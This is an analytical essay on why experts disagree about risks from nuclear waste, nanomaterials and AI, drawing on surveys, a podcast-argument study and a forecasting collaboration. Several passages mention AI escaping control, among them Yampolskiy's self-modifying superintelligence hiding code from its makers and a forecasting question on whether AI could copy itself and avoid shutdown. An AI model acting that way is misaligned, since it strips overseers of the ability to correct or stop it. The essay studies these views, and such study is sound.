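Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers from several disciplines about nuclear waste and other environmental risks. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They were also more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

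Employers mattered independently of discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to rate nuclear risks higher than business consultants and scientists in federal organizations or private laboratories did. Their employers' interests could explain the split among government scientists, because the federal government had to find somewhere to put nuclear waste and the states were the places it might go. The Delphi study of AI risks puts all its government experts in one category, which could hide a similar split.

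*From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) later compared two groups from opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The first was 872 scientific and technical staff at four US national laboratories, two of which did nuclear weapons research. The second was 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. Everyone in both groups had at least a master's degree.

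Survey respondents considered three models of how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. In the threshold model, doses below some level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than they would in the linear model. 70% of the laboratory staff and 48% of the Union's members thought the threshold model was the most likely.

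Barke and colleagues then asked which model should be the basis for safety rules. Excluding those who didn't know, 53% of the laboratory staff and 50% of the Union's members chose a more cautious model than the one they believed. Fewer than 1% of either group chose a less cautious one. The two groups therefore disagreed about radiation but were about equally inclined to add a safety margin. If the survey had only asked how dangerous radiation is, some people might have included the margin in their answer while others left it out.

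Affiliation probably doesn't explain the whole 22-point gap in belief. People join the Union because they share its concerns, so selection must account for some of the gap. The groups also differed in training. Life scientists made up 29% of the Union's members, while engineers and physical scientists made up 86% of the laboratory staff.

### Nanotechnology scientists and regulators

*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of American and Canadian experts about nanomaterials, which are engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules. At the time, there was little evidence about the harm these materials might do. The sample included 180 scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 121 health and safety scientists such as toxicologists, and 103 regulators, meaning government scientists and officials who assess or manage the risks.

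The experts rated 14 uses and situations from "almost no risk" to "high risk". Developers gave every one the lowest average rating and regulators the highest, but the groups largely agreed on which were riskier. Changing the mix of experts on such a panel would raise or lower the ratings without much changing their order.

Beaudrie and colleagues combined the ratings into an index with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Developers averaged −0.20, health and safety scientists 0.07 and regulators 0.26. A randomly chosen regulator would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Group membership explained 3.9% of the variance, slightly less than the 5 to 10% that Sjöberg attributed to worldviews.

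Beaudrie and colleagues then tested whether this gap came from group membership itself or from attitudes more common in some groups. They used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts a score when the others are held fixed. They began with group alone and added other factors in five steps. If attitudes account for the gap, a regulator and a developer with the same attitudes should give about the same ratings, and the coefficient for being a regulator should fall towards zero once attitudes are included.

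| Factors in the regression | Coefficient for regulators compared with developers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | 0.22 | 3.9% |
| Adding sex, education and year of degree | 0.18 | 7.4% |
| Adding discipline and type of employer | 0.06 | 7.9% |
| Adding belief that the risks or benefits are new | 0.02 | 16.9% |
| Adding attitudes to regulation, including precaution | 0.00 | 24.6% |
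| Adding ratings of ten other technologies | 0.04 | 39.3% |

In the full regression, experts saw more risk if they thought the risks of nanomaterials were new and uncertain, favoured precautionary regulation, or gave other technologies high risk ratings. Being a regulator made almost no difference once these attitudes were held fixed. Beaudrie and colleagues conclude that the gap between groups came from each group's typical attitudes and not from group membership itself.

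But most of the gap had disappeared before they added any attitudes to the regression. The largest fall, from 0.18 to 0.06, came when they added discipline and type of employer, which nearly match group membership in this sample. Of the developers, 85% had trained only in the physical sciences, compared with 6% of regulators. And 97% of regulators worked for government, compared with 8% of developers and 1% of health and safety scientists. The sample had few regulators outside government and few government scientists who weren't regulators, so the regression can't separate the effect of being a regulator from the effect of working for government.

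Even a coefficient of zero wouldn't show that institutions have no influence. Suppose that working for a regulator raises people's preference for precaution by one point, and that each point adds half a point to their risk ratings. The job would then raise their ratings by half a point. But a regulator and a developer with the same preference for precaution would give the same ratings, so the coefficient for group membership would be zero. It would also be zero if cautious people chose to become regulators and the job never changed them. Beaudrie and colleagues accept that institutional cultures, training and experience may have produced the attitudes.

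The ratings may also influence the attitudes. The novelty measure included the claim that nanomaterials pose risks that the same materials in bulk do not, and the precaution measure included the claim that government should restrict commercial development until studies show how to control the risks. People who already think nanomaterials are dangerous will probably agree with both.

The ratings of other technologies are more informative about the four routes. On average, the three groups were about equally worried about these technologies, which included pesticides, vaccines and nuclear power plants. If regulatory agencies attracted anxious people or made their staff generally anxious, regulators should have been more worried about these too. Their extra worry was specific to nanomaterials, and so was the developers' confidence. Interest could explain this, because developers' careers depend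 on nanomaterials and not on pesticides. Knowledge could also explain it, if each group's job taught it different things about nanomaterials.

Developers also agreed more strongly that nanomaterials offer benefits that bulk materials can't (an average of 3.50 on a four-point scale) than that they pose risks that bulk materials don't (2.89). The gap among regulators was only 0.14, which could be chance. Beaudrie and colleagues interpret the developers' gap as optimism. The developers' two answers are logically consistent, since a material could have new uses without new dangers, but properties that make a material newly useful could also make it harmful in new ways.

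Fieldwork gives a better idea of how such attitudes might form. For *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017), Johansson spent a year among nanoscientists in Sweden and another among nanoscientists and toxicologists in California, and interviewed 103 people. The nanoscientists, who developed the materials, weren't careless, since they had the same standards of safe laboratory work as the toxicologists. But they played down the risks and spoke of their materials with affection, while the toxicologists stressed how unpredictable the materials were.

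Nanomaterial developers do much of their work in cleanrooms, where they cover themselves to avoid contaminating the experiment. After years of protecting materials from people, they may find it harder to see those materials as a danger to people. That would be socialization through work routines, but selection could also explain why developers and toxicologists differ, if people who were already worried about nanomaterials chose to study their toxicity.

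### Whether the people closest to a technology know best

Developers could reply that they rate nanomaterials as safer because they know them better. On this view, outsiders mistake unfamiliarity with a material for danger, and the gap in ratings should close as they learn more. Developers were also more confident, with 11% saying they didn't know whether the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed its risks, compared with 23% of regulators.

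But people who study harm know things that developers may not. A developer knows how to make a particle and what it can do in a device, but a toxicologist is more likely to know whether it passes through cell walls or gets from the lungs into the bloodstream. Similarly, the life scientists who worried most about nuclear waste probably knew more about living tissue than the engineers did, though less about reactors.

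Regulators know how well the rules work, and this can make them more worried. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2013), in *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies*, analysed the answers of the 254 experts in the survey who said they lived in the United States. All three groups tended to think that government agencies were unprepared for the risks of nanomaterials, and regulators thought so most strongly. If only loyalty to their employers had shaped their answers, they would have rated the agencies as better prepared. They may have known more about the agencies' weaknesses, although agencies that seem unprepared can also ask for larger budgets.

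The British toxicologists provide some evidence about whether experience makes experts less worried. Slovic and colleagues showed them all the same results from four studies of an unnamed chemical, on male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only 8 of the 312 agreed with an official American panel on all four.

Toxicologists with more years of experimental work tended to see slightly stronger evidence of cancer in animal tests, and so did those who often worked with animals. The correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.16), and recognizing cancer in rats is a different task from predicting it in people. Still, these results make it harder to attribute industry toxicologists' doubts to their greater experience of testing.

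The experts' answers on low-dose radiation can be compared with an independent estimate. In 2005, a US National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence for the linear model had become stronger, though uncertainties remained. Critics of nuclear power had complained that the nominees for the committee favoured looser safety standards, so bias against the nuclear industry is unlikely to explain its conclusion.

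If the committee was right, the 70% of laboratory staff and 48% of the Union's members who favoured the threshold model underestimated the danger of small doses. The Union's members weren't necessarily better judges overall, because those who chose the supralinear model would have overestimated it. But most of the laboratory staff did not reach the committee's answer despite working close to nuclear technology. Few of them were life scientists, and an engineer can know how a reactor works without knowing what a small dose of radiation does to a cell.

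## The view that features of the risk drive the ratings

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied the hazards being rated rather than the worldviews or employers of the people rating them. They asked why people accept some technologies but demand strict control of others that kill fewer people. They concluded that certain qualities, such as being new or hard to control, make a hazard seem riskier to almost everyone. If the same is true of AI, an engineer at a frontier company and a campaigner against that company should both find an engineered pandemic more alarming than a biased hiring tool, and for much the same reasons. The campaigner might still rate both dangers higher than the engineer does.

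### Dread and unfamiliarity

Studies in this tradition, known as the psychometric paradigm, usually go through five steps:

1. Participants rate a long list of hazards on qualities such as how new each one is, how well scientists understand it and how much control people have over it.
2. They also rate how risky each hazard is overall.
3. Researchers average the answers over participants, which leaves one number per hazard for each quality.
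4. They run a factor analysis, which finds qualities that tend to go together across hazards and replaces each cluster with a single score, called a factor.
5. They use regression to see how well the factors predict the average riskiness of each hazard.

This usually yields two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that people find frightening and uncontrollable and that could kill many at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood. Nuclear power scores high on both factors and bicycles score low on both, while handguns are dreaded but familiar.

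*Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1985 study in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had three groups of laypeople and one group of risk-assessment experts rate 30 hazards on nine qualities. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, captured 77 to 84% of the variance in the nine qualities. Among the lay groups, these factors also explained about 50 to 61% of the variance in how risky the hazards seemed.

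Slovic and others later proposed that many of these judgments rely on an affect heuristic, in which people judge risk and benefit from one overall feeling, so whatever seems beneficial also seems safe. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and her colleagues gave people information only about a technology's benefits or only about its risks. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks. An AI researcher who loves building models could make the same mistake, which would probably lower their ratings of every AI danger.

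### Whether experts follow the death toll

In the 1985 study, dread and unfamiliarity explained only about 4% of the variance in the experts' riskiness ratings. Their ratings were more closely related to the number of deaths each hazard was expected to cause. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Many people concluded that the public responds to dread while experts respond to deaths.

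Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence for this conclusion or for the claim that experts' judgments were more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the laypeople in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk judgments. Sex is an obvious example, since women often give higher risk ratings than men, as they did among the British toxicologists, and an expert panel may be mostly men.

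There was especially little evidence on accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe report in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had compared experts' and laypeople's judgments of the size of risks with actual death rates. The experts in that study were more accurate, but there were only 15 of them, from various fields. Someone who specializes in one hazard on a list of 30 may know little more than a layperson about the other 29.

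Part of the contrast could also come from how people use the word "risk". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes risk as the probabilities and costs of bad events from risk as how people perceive the events and their consequences. Experts who have learned to use "risk" to mean expected deaths will base their ratings on death tolls, even if they dread nuclear accidents as much as anyone. But AI takeovers have no death toll, so experts have to base their ratings of them on something else.

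### What averages hide

The third step, averaging over participants, can make dread look more important than it is to many of the people in a study. Suppose four invented raters, Carla, Dev, Ella and Finn, agree about how much dread three AI dangers inspire, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then rate the risk of each danger on the same scale:

| Rater | Chatbot errors (dread 2) | Job losses (dread 5) | Engineered pandemic (dread 8) | Correlation of dread with risk |
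|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Dev | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.76 |
| Ella | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Finn | 6 | 4 | 2 | −1.00 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 |

Only Carla's ratings rise in step with dread. Ella's are unrelated to it, and Finn rates the least dreaded danger highest, perhaps because chatbots make errors every day. Yet the averages in the bottom row also rise with dread, so a study that reported only that row would find a perfect correlation. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, complain that experimental psychologists often report that participants judged one thing worse than another without saying how many of them did.

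Real data show the same effect in a milder form. In a 1988 study by Nancy Kraus and Slovic, which Willis and colleagues summarize, participants rated hazards that the researchers had described by seven qualities. The qualities typically explained 94% of the variance in the averaged riskiness ratings. When Kraus and Slovic analysed each of the 96 participants separately, the qualities typically explained 69% of the variance, and only 27% for one person.

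A bigger problem with applying the paradigm to expert disagreement about AI is that the usual analysis explains why people think one hazard is riskier than another, not why one person thinks a given hazard is riskier than another person does. Dread could explain very well why pandemics get higher ratings than chatbot errors without explaining why Carla gives pandemics a 9 and Finn gives them a 2. In the table, dread explains none of the disagreement between raters, because all four feel the same dread.

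Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed their own data in this way, comparing people's ratings of one hazard at a time. The correlation between dread and risk fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19. Willis and colleagues point out that such comparisons make two changes at once, because they stop averaging the ratings and look at differences between people instead of between hazards. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated the two changes in a survey in Santiago, Chile. Each change reduced how well the qualities explained the risk ratings, by a similar amount.

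In three of the studies that Willis and colleagues review, qualities such as dread explained averages of 22%, 24% and 29% of the variance in different people's ratings of the same hazard. That is well above the 5 to 10% that Sjöberg attributed to worldviews, but the comparison is too favorable to the psychometric paradigm. "I dread this" and "this is risky" are nearly the same opinion, so one will predict the other whatever caused them both. A worldview question, such as whether government interferes too much, is less similar to a question about nuclear waste.

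### AI experts and the German public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied the psychometric approach to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. *AI & Society* published the paper in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

The survey covered 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or become within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on four dimensions: how likely the scenario was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The preprint of August 2025 gives these averages:

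| Dimension | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts rated risk about 15 points lower than the public did, and benefit about 20 points higher. Rowe and Wright's criticism applies here too, because men made up 78% of the experts but 48% of the public, and the typical expert was 14 years younger. Sex alone can't explain the whole gap in risk, since women would have to rate risk about 50 points higher than men do. But age, education and sex together might explain a good part of it.

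Brauner and colleagues also examined how much risk and benefit counted towards the overall verdict. They did this by comparing people, using each person's average ratings, and again by comparing scenarios, using each scenario's average ratings. These are the changes in overall value that went with a 10-point rise in risk or benefit, with the other held fixed:

| Comparison | Group | 10 points more risk | 10 points more benefit |
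|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | Experts | −2.0 | +6.2 |
| Between people | Public | −3.6 | +7.0 |
| Between scenarios | Experts | −4.8 | +8.0 |
| Between scenarios | Public | −5.0 | +7.1 |

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does. The comparison between people supports this. Experts who saw more risk in AI than other experts did were only slightly more negative about it overall, whereas worried members of the public were much more negative, and this difference is probably too large to be chance. But the comparison between scenarios doesn't support the conclusion, because both groups rated riskier scenarios more negatively to about the same degree. Experts apparently did take risk into account when deciding which uses of AI were bad.

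The evidence on the affect heuristic shows the same pattern. Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation among experts was only −0.30, which suggests that they relied less on one overall feeling. Between scenarios, though, the correlations were almost identical, at −0.53 for the experts and −0.52 for the public. Some of this between-scenario correlation isn't due to feelings, because some scenarios, such as the destruction of humanity, are both dangerous and useless.

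Participants also answered quickly, typically finishing the whole survey in under ten minutes. They gave 75 ratings, including a fifth set that Brauner and colleagues left out of the analysis, so they typically spent less than eight seconds on each. Brauner and colleagues accept that they captured gut reactions more than considered opinions. An expert who spends an hour on a forecast may rely much less on feeling, or may use the time to justify an initial feeling.

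### A shared order or a different one

If features of the hazards drive the ratings, groups of experts who see the same features should put the risks in roughly the same order. They can still differ in how high they rate risks in general, and in how much weight they give each feature. As a formula, a group's rating of a risk would be:

rating = group's general level + (weight on dread × dread) + (weight on unfamiliarity × unfamiliarity)

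If worldviews drive the ratings, egalitarians and hierarchists should rank the risks in different orders, with egalitarians placing discrimination higher and hierarchists placing misuse by outsiders higher.

Brauner and colleagues' data fit quite well with the prediction that experts and the public rank risks in the same order. Across the 71 scenarios, the experts' average risk ratings correlate at about 0.80 with the public's. The experts were generally calmer than the public, but they gave higher risk ratings to 17 scenarios. For example, they were much less worried about AI flying planes (−13 against the public's 37) but more worried about AI favouring certain groups of people (62 against 38).

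*Scientists versus Regulators* found similar agreement among groups of nanotechnology experts, whose overall risk ratings differed but who largely agreed on which uses were riskier. The closest test of the whole prediction is Willis and DeKay's (2007) *The Roles of Group Membership, Beliefs, and Norms in Ecological Risk Perception*, in which 56 people from government, industry, environmental groups and the general public rated 34 environmental hazards. Factor analysis gave very similar results in all four groups, which suggests they perceived the hazards in similar terms. But the groups weighted the factors differently. Compared with the others, the general public gave less weight to ecological impacts and more to how well scientists understood a hazard and how it affected the look of a place. With about 14 people per group, the study could detect only large differences.

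Worldviews could still have influenced the ratings. The AI experts and the German public each probably included both egalitarians and hierarchists. If the mix was similar, the two groups' average ratings would put the risks in a similar order even if worldviews had shaped every individual's answers. The groups would also agree if some dangers really are worse than others and most people can tell which.

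The psychometric view could still be right if two groups ranked the risks differently, because the groups might give different weights to the same features. This could happen even if their politics were identical. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic scores 8 for dread and 3 for unfamiliarity, and a gradual loss of human control scores 4 for dread and 8 for unfamiliarity. A group that puts 80% of its weight on dread and 20% on unfamiliarity would rate the pandemic higher, by 7.0 to 4.8. A group that puts 30% on dread and 70% on unfamiliarity would rate the loss of control higher, by 6.8 to 4.5.

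A better test would use a formula that predicts ratings from the features of each risk, with a separate baseline and separate weights for each group, and check whether worldviews explain any of the remaining differences. Researchers would need the same experts to rate every risk, which the Delphi study did not ask of its panel. They would also need a worldview score for each expert and a measure of each risk's dread and unfamiliarity. If egalitarians rated discrimination higher than the formula predicts for them, and hierarchists rated it lower, the features would not fully explain the ratings. If the remaining differences were unrelated to worldview, that would count against Douglas and Kahan's view.

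The dread scores should come from people outside the panel. An egalitarian may dread discrimination because of their values, and if the formula used their own dread score, it would attribute the effect of their worldview to the hazard. An experiment would avoid this problem. Half the experts could read that the damage from an AI failure would be permanent, and half that engineers could repair it within a year, with the same number of deaths in both versions. If features drive the ratings, both egalitarians and hierarchists should rate the permanent version higher.

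### Whether dread explains the prominence of catastrophe

AI catastrophes have nearly every quality that the psychometric paradigm associates with high perceived risk. They could kill huge numbers of people at once, the victims would have little control over them, and scientists have never observed one. So a sceptic could argue that experts talk about extinction because it's frightening, and that less frightening harms do more damage.

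The public's answers in Brauner and colleagues' survey give this view some support. The public rated the likelihood that AI destroys humanity within ten years at −20 on a scale from −100 to 100, while the experts rated it at −76. The ratings for AI that humans can no longer control were 18 and −24. Dread might have made these outcomes seem more likely to the public. But the public's answers were also closer to the middle of the scale for many pleasant scenarios, such as AI improving our health, so some of the gap may only reflect the public's uncertainty.

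The experts' answers fit the sceptic's argument poorly. They ranked the destruction of humanity 23rd of the 71 scenarios for risk, with a rating of 31, compared with 78 for misuse by criminals. If dread had driven their ratings, that scenario should have been near the top. The experts probably rated it low because they thought it so unlikely. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so its exact rank is uncertain, but a 47-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The answers came from academics in 2025 or earlier, and may not represent the views of company staff or safety researchers, or the same academics' views now.

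The Delphi panel took catastrophe more seriously, but dread doesn't easily explain its ranking either. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest mean severity, though few people dread companies releasing products too early. Neither study measured dread directly, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed to the ratings.

Even if dread does raise experts' ratings, it may be a response to things that matter. A 1% chance of losing a million people in a year amounts to the same number of expected annual deaths as the certain loss of 10,000. A government could reasonably pay more to avoid the first, because a country that loses a million people at once may also lose the hospitals and trade it needs to recover.

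Permanence matters for a similar reason. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage a year. If its owners can shut it down after one year, the expected loss is $100 million. If nobody can shut it down for 20 years, the expected loss is $2 billion, although the expected loss per year is the same.

Poor understanding can also justify a higher estimate. An expert may think it equally likely that the chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The right overall estimate is about 5%, the average of the two. Someone who chose 1% as a middle figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

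These arguments support giving such harms more weight than a simple death count would, but not adding more for dread once an expert has allowed for scale, permanence and uncertainty. An expert on the Delphi panel who moved points to "catastrophic" because the outcome would be terrible would have counted its severity twice. The extra caution belongs in the choice of safety rules, where many of the scientists surveyed about low-dose radiation put it.

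## The view that experts disagree over forecasts and causes

On this view, experts base their risk ratings on premises, mostly about how AI will develop and what will follow, and they give different ratings because they accept different premises. Two experts can have the same politics and employer, and be equally horrified by human extinction, yet give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of 100 because one expects AI to stay controllable and the other doesn't. If this view is right, experts who agree on the premises should give similar ratings whatever their politics, and an expert who changes their mind about a premise should change their rating too.

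Moderate disagreement over premises can produce much larger disagreement over a risk rating. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI systems far more capable than people, goals that set those systems against humanity, the means to kill everyone, and a society that fails to stop them. Suppose also that one expert gives each step a 69% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each step 19%. Multiplying the steps gives a 23% chance of catastrophe for the first expert and 0.13% for the second, so a less than fourfold difference on each step becomes a more than 170-fold difference in the result.

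### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong revised in September 2026, looks for the premises behind public arguments about AI. It uses 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026, in which researchers, executives and writers talk for two or three hours.

Language models did the reading. Two of them worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. They summarized what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting each one. This produced 1,943 conclusions. The models sorted the premises into five types, illustrated here with claims from the interviews:

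- Current fact: companies train AI on computers that are connected to the internet.
- Forecast: AI will make many jobs go away.
- Causal claim: talking to an AI friend makes people less lonely.
- Definition: true connection means being deeply seen and understood.
- Value judgment: replacing human company with AI is undesirable.

People often leave premises unstated, so the models also supplied those an argument needed to make sense. Guests left 42.5% of the value judgments unstated, compared with 9% of the current facts.

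The models then paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs for existential risk. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other and checked whether settling one contradiction would remove another. A root disagreement is a contradiction that doesn't depend on any other.

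Koçak and colleagues compared the share of root disagreements of each type with a baseline, the type's share of all the premises in the paired arguments. If guests were equally likely to clash over any premise, the two figures would match. The baselines are in brackets:

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
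| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value judgment | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only 39% of the premises. Guests disagreed over value judgments less often than expected from the baseline, by a margin too large to be chance.

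In the debate about AI companionship, by contrast, experts sometimes disagree about values rather than forecasts or causes. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, argued that such systems can reduce loneliness, and said that 80% of conversations left users feeling better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the figure but objected that human company is preferable, so the models classified both of their root disagreements as value judgments. Many optimists and pessimists about companionship didn't contradict each other at all, since their conclusions were incompatible in only 26% of pairs, compared with 82% of pairs on existential risk.

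The companionship figures are less reliable than the others because they come from only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The excess of root disagreements about values and definitions could be due to chance. Causal claims were still the most common type of root disagreement about companionship, and they were clearly above their baseline.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but the study reports no human check of the comparisons between arguments. For existential risk, both independent models found the contradiction in 74% of cases, and in those cases they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Some labels are also doubtful. The historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI that captures human intimacy as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction, and the models labeled this a current fact. Few people would call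 something a weapon of mass destruction without also condemning it, so the share of value judgments may be too low.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fridman that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so engineers could add safeguards at each stage, as they had with turbojets. He also argued that people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue, and that earlier technologies had always prompted countermeasures.

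Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Such a system would keep improving and modifying itself, and could store parts of its code where its makers couldn't check them. Permanent safety would require hugely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which no one has ever achieved, and a failure that caused extinction could not be corrected.

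The models found seven contradictions between the two arguments, and three of them were roots:

- They make different forecasts about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- They make different causal claims about whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.
- They disagree about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance, which the models classed as a current fact.

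According to the models, the other four contradictions would disappear if the two men agreed about how gradual progress will be. That is hard to believe for at least one of them, which concerns whether better systems are also more controllable. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve slowly and still think that a system able to rewrite itself will eventually violate any guarantee made about it.

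Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy don't disagree about values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues that the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy argues that nobody can permanently reduce it to zero. Both claims could be true, as they are of turbojets, which engineers have made very safe and which still occasionally fail. But someone who accepted both claims would still have to make a value judgment about how much risk of extinction to tolerate.

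Still, Yampolskiy and LeCun expect very different futures, so a different tolerance for risk can't be the main thing dividing them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and that LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

### Differences between professions

The supplement to the podcast study also shows that guests' professions predict their attitudes. Its analysis pools all AI topics and compares guests who discussed similar topics. The odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were 43% lower for industry leaders than for academics, and 55% lower for technical staff in industry. For guests from the arts and media, the odds were 2.6 times as high as for academics.

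The evidence that experts disagree over forecasts and causes comes from people whose attitudes also vary with their work. The two findings are compatible. Working in industry could lead people to expect gradual progress, or people who expect it could be more willing to work in industry. In either case, comparing their arguments would show a disagreement over a forecast.

The guests also spoke under their own names, and an executive might be more worried than they could comfortably say on a podcast. Anonymous surveys are therefore a better guide to whether employers affect what people believe.

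### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree only because they have different premises, bringing them together to examine those premises should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarizes an attempt by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and their colleagues to do this through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They later published an account in *Risk Analysis*.

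The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were specialists in the field. They were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

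Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The discussions explained little of even the small fall in the concerned group. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

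Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations said that anyone's beliefs had shifted. 24% said they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

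The groups also agreed on AI's likely capabilities, with the median participant in each giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. If a catastrophe would require such AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe would be once that AI existed. The estimate is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about what such systems would do and how people would respond.

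The Forecasting Research Institute lists four questions that drove the gap:

- How long will it take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to extinction?
- Will killing every human remain difficult even for advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The two groups differed particularly widely on timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But they nearly agreed on the risk of extinction or a severe fall in population or well-being over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. This is good evidence for the forecast explanation, because a concerned group that was simply more hostile to AI, or more inclined to expect the worst,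 should also have given much higher estimates over a thousand years.

Short-term forecasts explained much less of the disagreement. The researchers asked participants for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, mattered even less.

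Some of the disagreement was about how to forecast. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. The podcast study found a similar dispute between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of their two root disagreements was about whether arguments for existential risk contain any testable claims.

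The Forecasting Research Institute calls these differences of "worldview", and they concern assumptions about how the world works and what counts as evidence. Douglas and Kahan use the word differently, to mean preferences about how society should be ordered. Nobody appears to have measured the participants' worldviews in that sense.

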